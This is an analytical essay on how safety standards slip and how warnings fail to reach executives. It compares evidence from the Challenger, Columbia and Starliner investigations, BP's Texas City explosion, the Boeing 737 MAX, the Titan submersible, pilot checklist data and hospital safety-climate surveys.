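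NASA headquarters knew about the O-ring damage before the Challenger accident, which also weakens the case for executive distance as a cause. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the full history of the damage in each joint. They recommended faster work on a fix but advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The shuttle kept flying, so headquarters lacked alarm about erosion in general rather than information. It was less well informed about the cold. None of the briefing's listed conclusions named low temperature as a danger, and the objection to a cold launch, raised the night before the accident, stopped two levels below headquarters.

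The Commission thought the Challenger launch would have been "highly unlikely" had the decision-makers known all the facts, and the launch director said he would have waited for 53°F. But he said this after seven colleagues had died, when he could hardly have answered otherwise. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held its own inquiry and concluded that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, more than poor communication.

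### Conformity, power or calculation

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. This wording covers two different charges, since managers who knew and launched anyway were making an amoral calculation, whereas those who only should have known fit Vaughan's account of people following procedure.

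Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, gave evidence that fits neither account well, because they described an argument that engineers made and lost. While his colleagues in Utah were off the line, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. Charles Perrow, to whose work on accidents Vaughan was partly responding, drew on this kind of evidence in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* to object that she had put culture in the place of power. He argued that managers on the call had used their authority to override people who knew better.

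Even the strongest opponents of the launch had normalised some of the risk, because they were working to a safety standard that had already shifted. Their protest that night was about the cold. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying with eroded rings "under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions that the shuttle had already flown in. His side also based its proposed limit of 53°F on precedent. The flight at that temperature had suffered the worst leakage of gas past the field-joint rings, and a cautious engineer starting afresh would hardly have chosen it as a safe limit. Thiokol chose it because the shuttle had returned from that flight.

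Acceptance of the joint was never complete. Ray's objections dated from 1977, Boisjoly had turned against the joint by July 1985, and the manager who wrote "HELP!" believed that Thiokol should ship no more motors. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Normalisation here meant that the organisation officially accepted the joint, and people who were still worried had to argue against that position.

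Amoral calculation in the strict sense has less support. In the first conference that evening, Thiokol had suggested a delay until noon or the afternoon. A manager who believed there was a serious chance of losing the shuttle had little to gain by refusing to wait a few hours, although Mulloy's remark about April suggests that he thought the precedent would do more harm than the delay. Boisjoly said the managers were under great pressure and had made a very tough decision, and he did not accuse them of knowingly gambling. Self-interest is easier to see at Thiokol, whose managers, the Commission concluded, reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, but they could have done so without believing that people would die.

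Vaughan's claim of conformity to procedure is also too broad. Mulloy had the authority to issue his waivers, and reviewers did examine the damage, but the failure to report the launch constraint to Level II breached NASA's requirements.

The explanations are best applied to different parts of the accident. Normalisation explains why the shuttle was still flying with that joint in January 1986. The customer's authority and the reversed burden of proof explain, much better than normalisation does, why a recommendation against launching became a recommendation to launch within half an hour. Distance explains why nobody outside the argument had a chance to stop the launch. All of these factors may have been necessary for the accident.

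### Columbia as a partial second test

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The damaged wing failed on re-entry on 1 February 2003, and another crew of seven died.

The foam loss that destroyed Columbia closely paralleled the O-ring problem. *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, says that engineers at first thought foam loss dangerous because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so soft that a light press of the thumbnail marked them. The design requirements ruled out any shedding of foam. Yet foam may have come off on every mission, and foam from the ramp near the front of the tank, the source of the piece that doomed Columbia, had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, as the board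 reported in *History As Cause* (2003). The board found that NASA had tolerated this "without sufficient engineering justification". It also criticised the programme's safety staff, who were supposed to act as a check, for their silence. Days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a block of foam for reporters and doubted that it could have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan thinks his predecessor might have said the same about the O-rings.

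Columbia offers better evidence for executive distance than Challenger, because the damage could have been inspected for two weeks. Engineers at the main shuttle contractor classed the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside the range of earlier ones, according to a case study by NASA (2013). The military had cameras that might have photographed the wing in orbit, and there was a formal procedure for requesting them. The board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three requests for such pictures, which NASA never obtained, and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. As at Thiokol, some of the people closest to the evidence had not accepted the event as normal, but others made the decision.

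The Columbia investigation is not an independent confirmation of the theory. The board consulted Vaughan, who had proposed it, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Both accidents also involved the same agency, the same vehicle and much of the same management structure, so they may share causes unrelated to how standards slip in general. The board, like the Rogers Commission, also knew from the start that the flight had ended in disaster. An independent test would need investigators with no stake in the theory to read records from several programmes without knowing which had ended in disaster.

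The Columbia accident counts against the rival explanation that a few bad managers caused the Challenger accident. If they had, replacing them should have helped. But after a round of reforms, different people accepted a different kind of damage in much the same way.

### Starliner, 2024 to 2026

A more recent NASA investigation drew less on Vaughan's work. It concerned Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew did not have full control of the craft. NASA chartered an independent team to investigate in February 2025. The team finished its report that November, and NASA released it in February 2026.

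As with Challenger and Columbia, the problem had appeared on earlier flights. Ten thrusters had shut down on the first uncrewed test in 2019 and three on the second in 2022. NASA's administrator wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026) that the inquiries after those flights often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that investigators found NASA had then agreed to fly a crew without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. For 41 months of a five-year period, the programme had been within six months of a scheduled launch date.

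The burden of proof was again reversed. In the team's 66 interviews across all ranks, some people felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One described opposing the majority as "pushing a rock uphill". Isaacman blamed senior leaders for being too little involved as the argument over the crew's return grew bitter. He also traced part of the trouble to an earlier choice to supervise Boeing lightly, which left NASA without the knowledge to judge the craft. This distance between customer and supplier was more a matter of knowledge than of rank.

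The interviews took place after the mission had gone badly, and everyone at NASA knows the Challenger story, so witnesses may have described what they saw in similar terms. The team also found a more calculated motive. Managers wanted two companies able to fly crews, which influenced how they judged the risk. Isaacman added that concern for the programme's reputation helped keep NASA from declaring the flight a mishap until 2026.

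The argument over Starliner ended differently from those before both shuttle accidents. NASA decided in 2024 to bring the capsule back without its crew, who came home on another company's spacecraft in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board.

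## What accident inquiries found inside companies

Unlike NASA, a public agency funded by Congress, companies have shareholders, executive bonuses and competitors, any of which might change how standards slip or how far bad news gets passed on. After several company disasters, government investigators obtained internal documents that show what people had come to tolerate, what pressure they were under, and who knew about it.

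### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out. The liquid reached the top, ran down through relief valves into a venting drum and shot out of the drum's open stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the resulting vapour. All of the dead were contractors who had no part in the restart. They were in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

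The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) examined the computer records of all 19 start-ups of a refinery tower from April 2000 to the day of the explosion. The written procedure required operators to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet, the midpoint of a gauge that could read no higher than about nine feet. In 15 start-ups, including the last, the liquid rose past the top of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start-up. BP treated none of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal.

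Operators overfilled because the level swung sharply during start-ups, and if it dropped too low it could wreck the furnace that heated the liquid. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The CSB concluded that operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much. The procedure was little help because nobody had updated it as the equipment changed. Managers still certified it as current every year and let operators mark any step "not applicable".

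The liquid had therefore risen above the gauge's range in fourteen start-ups without an explosion. That record is compatible, at the 95% bound, with an explosion risk of up to about 19% per start-up. The liquid also rose much higher in the last start-up than in the others. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it stood at 158 feet, while the badly calibrated gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling.

The venting drum was a different kind of departure, closer to calculation than to normalisation, because somebody compared costs. It released vapour into the open air, whereas a safer design would have burned it in a flare. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had a standard that required replacing such drums during major modifications, and BP later had one too. But in 1997 Amoco replaced this drum with a similar one. In 2002 BP engineers proposed a flare, and the company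 chose a cheaper option, although this does not mean it expected the design to kill people. The drum's stack had eight serious releases before 2005, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

### How far the warnings travelled at BP

After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery's manager thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training staff shrank from 28 to eight. In late 2004 executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the site's leader got less than half of that cut reversed.

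Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they had been unaware of the overfilling, although the records were on a computer that managers could have checked. Warnings about the refinery's general condition, however, reached people much higher in the company.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | More than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years, and "serious concerns" about a major accident | Executives in London | Repairs mainly to docks, tanks and utilities |
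| March 2004 | "Widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic safety rules across BP | Chief executive of refining and marketing | A campaign on personal safety rules |
| October 2004 | Three deaths at Texas City that year, with photographs of the dead | The same chief executive and the senior team | Programmes to make workers follow rules |
| February 2005 | A staff survey showing an "exceptional degree of fear" of catastrophe | A group vice-president | Praise for the site's efforts |

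The executives just below the top of BP had plenty of warnings, but they judged safety mainly by the injury rate, which mostly reflects falls and other simple accidents and is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. Leaks and similar releases at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the site reported its "best ever" injury rate. A vice-president for safety told investigators that executives had considered stepping in further but held back because injury rates had improved.

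Bonuses also encouraged managers to put cost before safety. Cost targets made up half of the site's bonus and safety a tenth, and the injury rate was the only safety measure. In 2003 BP stopped counting the completion of process-safety tasks, which guard against fires and explosions, towards the bonus. Completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to the bonus change.

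BP's safety reports lost detail above the refining division. Under BP's policy, each site's leader was to report on safety to the group chief executive every year. In practice, a vice-president's staff merged the refineries' reports, and the division merged them again with others. The 2004 version for the chief executive cited "real advancements" in safety but omitted Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. This resembles structural secrecy, although someone still had to decide to leave out the deaths.

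For the 2005 survey, consultants questioned 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They wrote that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among those "closest to the valve". Workers feared the failing equipment, yet they had come to treat an overfilled tower as a normal part of starting up. Normalisation can affect one practice even when workers fear many other hazards.

BP disputed part of this account. It stressed that operators would have prevented the explosion by following the procedure. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP's own inquiry did not name budget decisions as a root cause. The evidence on spending is mixed. A review by BP in 2002, before the explosion, linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. But in an industry comparison, Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its spending rose by a third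 in 2003 and 2004. Much of the increase went on breakdowns, so the earlier low spending may have led to the higher spending in those years.

### The 737 MAX and the software that grew

Texas City's operators had five years of start-ups to reassure them, but Boeing had a much shorter record with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

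Boeing fitted larger engines to an old airframe and used software called MCAS to correct the change in handling. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare moments when the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, so a failure of that sensor could activate it. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable.

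Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, whose A320neo threatened its sales. Updating the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines would avoid expensive simulator training if regulators treated the MAX as a version of the old model. The main inquiry, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), listed production pressure among its five themes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the other four as faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over its regulator.

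"Conflicted representation" refers to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorising some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf when it certifies aircraft. At Boeing, these employees did much of the safety analysis. They understood the aircraft well, but the company they were checking paid their salaries, so distance was only part of the problem. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

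The House committee found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots and withheld crucial information from the FAA and airlines, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Deliberate concealment does not fit structural secrecy and suggests that somebody expected an objection. The committee also wrote that schedule pressure was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme.

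Barkett and colleagues present the MAX as a case of normalised deviance, but the concept fits only loosely. As in Vaughan's account, people accepted a series of changes one at a time as MCAS grew. However, Boeing enlarged the software before any airline had flown it, so engineers could not have been reassured by a long run of good outcomes like the one that made O-ring damage seem ordinary. They may have drawn broader, vaguer reassurance from five decades of earlier 737s.

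The committee concluded that failures at Boeing and the FAA "played instrumental and causative roles" in the crashes, as quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. That is a reason to check its judgements about motive, but not to doubt the basic engineering history.

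### Boeing after the crashes

In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee. Among other reforms, the company decided that all engineers would report up to the chief engineer and gave employees an online portal for raising concerns in confidence. Congress then ordered an expert review, which provides rare evidence on whether such changes reduce executive distance.

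The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews with people from line workers to a director. The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Many employees could not describe the company's safety programmes or their purpose, and few people at any level knew the safety measures well.

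Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their own managers. The panel could not establish whether Boeing recorded and resolved those concerns. A manager who set someone's pay might also have to investigate a report from within the same chain of command. Boeing had moved the employees who act for the FAA into a more independent unit. The panel considered this an improvement but thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings.

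The panel also calculated how much safety counted towards Boeing executives' bonuses. In 2022, product safety made up a third of an operational score that had a 15% weight in the bonus. The final bonus was 116% of target, so safety accounted for about 4% of it. That was less than the 10% BP had used, although Boeing was at least measuring the safety of its product.

The panel's evidence is broad, but it describes Boeing in 2023 and early 2024, so it cannot show what caused crashes five years earlier. The work was mostly qualitative, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The evidence does show that a company can add a committee, a portal and a new reporting line and still leave many staff unsure where to take a concern. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of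 the panel's recommendations.

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that Boeing had not given factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts and recording the removal. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated lapses in that process. The case is closer to Texas City than to MCAS because factory workers often did not follow a written procedure.

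### Whether reports reached the directors

Company law deals with one form of executive distance. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, recognise a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on the company's main risks, or by consciously ignoring the reports from an existing system.

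The leading recent case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell after listeria in its ice cream killed three people in 2015. According to VanHofwegen, management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and the shareholder alleged that none had reached the board and that the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned them. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2019. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the claim concerned monitoring of "mission critical" issues, which for an ice cream maker plainly include food safety.

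In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that, before the crashes, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no established way to hear safety concerns from inside the company. The judge allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. The directors later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

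These rulings are weak evidence about what caused either disaster, because both courts were deciding whether a claim could go forward, and at that stage judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. They do establish that, on the facts alleged, managers can be familiar with a hazard central to the business even though the board does not discuss it.

The duty also has a gap when a company has normalised a danger. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) points out that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors therefore have a defence if they sincerely took a lack of warnings to mean that the company was safe, and this sincere belief is more likely when the danger has been thoroughly normalised.

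BP's case shows another limit of legal duties. They can make a board set up a reporting system, but they do much less to ensure that it reports the right figures or that any director can interpret them. BP's board had a committee that received safety reports, so a court applying the Delaware test (which did not govern BP, a British company) would have found a reporting system in place. But the system mostly reported injury figures, and no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

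### Titan, where the chief executive was on board

Standards can slip even when executives are close to the work, as they did at OceanGate, which operated the submersible Titan. The Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. One of them was OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who had designed the vessel and was piloting it (Michigan Public, 2025). There were no layers of management between him and the vessel, and he shared the risk with his passengers.

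The US Coast Guard published its investigation of the Titan submersible disaster in August 2025. Titan had repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nobody had certified its carbon-fibre hull, and PortNews reports that OceanGate did not investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives. NewsNation's *Titan submersible disaster was 'preventable,' Coast Guard says* reports that investigators also found "glaring disparities" between the company's written safety protocols and what it did, and a culture of downplaying and even falsifying safety information. They blamed a workplace that put money before safety, according to The Washington Times (2025).

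The uninvestigated anomalies look like normalisation, since the vessel had shown signs of trouble and come back. The uncertified hull does not, because OceanGate's decision to decline an outside standard explains it without any gradual slide. Rush's presence aboard counts against the usual kind of amoral calculation, in which managers risk other people's lives, since he presumably believed the vessel would survive. But he skirted regulations and ignored warnings, and investigators thought he would probably have faced criminal charges had he lived.

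Of the four kinds of distance, only distance in status was clearly large at OceanGate. Rush was close to the work in place and in reporting levels, and he knew the design well. But employees had little power over a man who was designer, pilot and employer, and Bahgat (2025) reports in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* that the Coast Guard found the company used "intimidation tactics". Moving executives closer to the danger would not have helped, but an outside certifier able to refuse the dive might have. The Titan case shows that standards can slip even when executives are close to the work, but it doesn't show whether distance makes matters worse in companies the size of BP or Boeing.

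### What inquiries cannot show

Sedlar and colleagues carried out the widest review of research on normalisation, covering 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They gathered studies that applied the idea of normalisation, so the review shows that researchers have found the idea useful in many industries, but it cannot show how often standards slip or how often this leads to an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence from every industry examined, but they go too far in suggesting that normalisation is a feature of any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure.

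Normalisation develops while nothing goes wrong, so most of it must be happening in organisations that have had no accident, and official inquiries rarely examine those organisations.

Reviews of BP allow a limited comparison between sites that had a disaster and sites that did not. A BP audit reported in March 2004 found weak leadership or accountability on safety in 28 of 35 business units. After the explosion at the Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that people tolerated serious deviations from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries. A fault shared by all five may have raised the risk at each of them, but it cannot explain why the explosion happened at Texas City and not at the others.

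Texas City differed from other refineries in degree. In 2004 it ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run, and it accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process-safety failures. Bad luck alone is therefore a less convincing explanation for the explosion there. But researchers would have to follow all 82 refineries and count the accidents at each to learn whether a low rank predicts explosions.

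Hindsight can also make an ordinary warning look prophetic. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan contained a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In the previous 30 years, 23 people had died there. If deaths continued at that average rate and were independent, the chance of at least one more would be 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18. Some of the deaths probably happened together, which would make the true figures lower. The warning was reasonable, but it added little to what the site's history already showed. The CSB reviewed over 30,000 documents, and an investigator who knows the ending will find some sentences among that many that seem to predict it.

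Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what people knew at the time, affects views of the venting drum. In 1992 the workplace safety regulator cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. Open venting was common enough for the CSB to recommend a national programme on such drums. If the tower had never overflowed, the decision not to fit a flare might have seemed an ordinary way to save money. Whether it was a bad decision depends on what managers could have known about the eight earlier releases.

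Investigators also choose how far up a company to look, and this affects the causes they find. BP's own inquiry emphasised procedures that operators had not followed. The CSB also examined budgets, bonuses and the board, and it openly modelled its approach on the Columbia investigation, which Vaughan had helped to shape. The CSB found organisational causes like NASA's partly because it asked the same questions.

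The computer records of the 19 start-ups are less open to these objections, because the control system logged them before anybody knew how the last one would end. They show beyond reasonable doubt that operators regularly filled the tower above the range of its level gauge and that BP did not investigate. Other refineries with similar towers could check their own start-up logs. If most of them also fill their towers above the gauge's range, the practice is common in the industry and rarely kills anyone. If few do, there is a much stronger case that it made Texas City more dangerous than other refineries.

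## Records and surveys from organisations without a disaster

Flight recorders, cockpit observers and staff surveys gather information whether or not anything goes wrong. They show how common slipped standards and executive distance are in organisations that have had no disaster.

### Takeoffs without a control check

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet overran a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, when its pilots tried to abandon a takeoff. All seven people aboard died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the flight controls still while an aircraft is parked. The manufacturer required pilots to move every control through its full range before takeoff, a check that would have exposed the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined data from the aircraft's earlier flights for its accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). It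 found that the pilots had not completed the check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs, and called the omission "habitual and not an anomaly".

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks takeoff by takeoff. The pilots made at least a partial check before seven of the first ten takeoffs on the recorder, but before only 11 of the other 166. Their only two complete checks came within the first 14 takeoffs. Like the start-up logs at Texas City, this record was made as the standard slipped, so hindsight did not shape it. It does not explain why skipping checks became a habit, a limit that Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) note in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*: flight data reliably show what happened but not why.

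After the Bedford crash, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out whether other pilots also failed to complete the checks. The NBAA analysed data from operators that routinely monitor their flights. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of these flights and no check before 2.03%. In all, they did not complete the required check before 17.66% of flights, compared with 98% for the Bedford crew.

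The gap is wider still for takeoffs with no check at all, which made up about 90% of the Bedford aircraft's takeoffs and 2% of the industry's. If the industry figure had also been 90%, the missing check would not help to explain why this crew crashed and others did not. The Bedford pilots skipped the check far more often than other crews, so their habit is more likely to have raised their risk. But across the industry, more than one flight in six left with an incomplete check, nearly always without harm.

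Two very different patterns could produce this average. If all 379 aircraft flew equally often, about nine crews as careless as Bedford's could account for every flight without a check, which would be normalisation of deviance in a few cockpits. Alternatively, every crew might forget the check about once in 50 flights, which would be ordinary forgetfulness across the industry. NBAA pooled anonymous data and published no breakdown by operator, so its figures can't distinguish between the two.

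The true rate for business aviation may be higher, because only about 1% of operators had a flight-data programme, and these were probably more careful than the rest. However, NBAA counted a check as partial if a single control fell short of full travel, so some partial checks may have been nearly complete.

The crash killed seven people but had a limited effect on other crews, most of whom had never seen a skipped or partial check cause trouble. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterwards. Part of that fall may have started earlier, since the rate had been 6.29% in January 2013. By December 2015 it had risen again to 2.03%. The share with partial checks hardly changed. Overall non-compliance was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

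### Observers in airline cockpits

Airlines also collect evidence through line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight. Crews volunteer, and the airline promises to keep them anonymous and not to punish them. Helmreich and colleagues developed the method at the University of Texas. They separate slips from "intentional noncompliance", a conscious violation of a procedure or regulation, such as skipping a required checklist.

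*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Common ones included reciting a checklist from memory and omitting altitude callouts. Some crews talked in front of the observer about breaking a procedure. This openness suggests that they saw the shortcut as normal, because people seldom announce what they think is wrong, although anonymity may also have made them bolder.

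Most departures from procedure had no bad result, but about 20% led to a further error or left the aircraft in a riskier state, such as flying too fast or too low. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) reports intentional departures from procedure on 40% of 700 flights observed in the US Air Force's transport command from 2019 to 2023. Crews mismanaged a departure on 10% of flights, but this rarely reduced the margin of safety.

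Crews who intentionally departed from procedure also made more unintentional errors. Werfelman reports an average of 2.1 such errors on flights with no intentional departure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Harder flights do not explain the difference, because all three groups faced about the same number of threats, such as storms or awkward instructions from controllers. But careless or tired crews may both skip checklists and make slips, in which case forcing them to read the checklist would not prevent all the other errors. An observer who has just seen a crew break a rule may also watch it more closely and so record more errors. Comparing the same pilots on flights with and without a departure would remove much of this doubt.

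The audits also show how often a risky choice turns out well. An approach is unstable if, close to the ground, the aircraft is too fast, too slow, sinking too quickly or out of line with the runway. Pilots should then usually break off and try again. About 4% of audited flights had an unstable approach, and crews broke off only 3% of those. They landed without incident in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in the other 10%. Pilots who carry on therefore make about nine good landings for every poor one, and even the poor ones rarely end in a crash. Starbuck and Milliken expected this kind of record to make people more confident.

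Slippage varies greatly between and within organisations. Some airlines had unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. Within a single airline, Helmreich and colleagues found that intentional departures from the rules made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another. They think a high figure can reflect a culture that disregards rules or rules that are badly designed, and that both usually apply. The Air Force treated bad design as a possible cause and used its audits to simplify checklists.

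Executives may not act on such figures even when they have them. James Klinect, who runs the company that holds the audit archive, complained at a safety conference that "there's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data". Airlines often passed the results to departments that were already busy with the latest emergency.

### Whether rocket builders learn from success

If success makes organisations complacent, a run of good results should teach them less than a failure does. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) tested this on rocket launches, where a failure is hard to hide, unlike a skipped checklist. It concludes that organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations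 that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. The statistical model implied that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai illustrates the argument with a flight of the space shuttle Atlantis on which insulating foam broke off and damaged a booster. The flight succeeded, and NASA barely followed up on the damage. When foam later destroyed Columbia, an investigation produced 29 recommendations. The physical warning was similar both times, but only the disaster was treated as a failure.

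The statistical result is less secure than the example. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested the usual method in this field, which predicts each result from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. They generated 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 attempts and a constant 1% chance of failure. The data therefore contained no learning, yet the method nearly always found strong evidence of learning from failure.

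The error comes from how the totals grow. Between an organisation's second failure and its third, for example, the total of past failures stays at two while the total of successes rises. The third failure ends that stretch, so it comes when the success count is at its highest for the stretch. The same happens between any two consecutive failures, so the method yields an estimate that successes make failure more likely. It also yields the opposite effect for past failures, which keeps the overall rate level. Chance alone can therefore produce the pattern that a theory of complacency predicts.

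Bennett and Snyder then analysed 111,719 American liver transplants. Using the usual method on a subset of these, they again found "learning", but only about half as much as they had found in random numbers. Using a better method, based only on recent results, they found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was slightly more likely to die too, perhaps because the centre was going through a bad period.

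This does not refute Madsen and Desai, as Bennett and Snyder acknowledge, because that study differs in detail from the simple version they tested, and its extra controls may reduce the problem. But it does mean that the launch data only weakly support the claim that success makes later failure more likely. Rockets also failed in about 9% of the launches studied, so their builders got frequent reminders of danger, which refineries and airlines do not.

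### What managers and frontline staff believe

Surveys can measure a part of executive distance directly by asking people of different ranks the same questions. They usually ask about safety climate, meaning what staff say about how much their organisation values safety. For *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008) surveyed 18,361 people in 92 hospitals and counted "problematic" answers, meaning ones that suggested a poor safety climate. After statistical adjustment, the share of problematic answers was 4.8 percentage points higher among frontline workers than among senior managers. The unadjusted figures below come from *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government agency that helped to fund the study.

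| Problematic answers | Senior managers | Frontline staff |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, whole survey | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| All staff, fear of blame or punishment | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Nurses, whole survey | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| Physicians, whole survey | 16.1% | 17.0% |

The difference between nurses and physicians is the most useful result for the theory of executive distance. Senior physicians usually go on treating patients, while most other senior managers stop working at the bedside when promoted. If contact with the work keeps managers realistic, senior physicians should agree more closely with their juniors, and they did. The researchers suggested this explanation but did not test it. Physicians also have higher status than nurses, so junior physicians may find it easier to tell their seniors what is wrong.

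A gap between ranks does not prove that managers are mistaken. The largest gap concerned fear of blame, and both groups could be describing their own situation accurately, since senior managers may have less to fear. About 30% of respondents said they had encountered unsafe care, and this share hardly varied by rank, so managers had seen some of the evidence too.

AHRQ also reports that hospitals with the widest gaps between managers' and frontline staff's answers tended to have the worst safety climates. The link is partly arithmetic, because very negative answers from frontline staff both lower a hospital's overall score and widen the gap.

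Chinese surveys found a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, managers gave problematic answers 7.45% of the time and physicians 10.19%. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* also found managers slightly more positive overall, but more negative than physicians and nurses about psychological safety, which is roughly whether people feel able to speak up.

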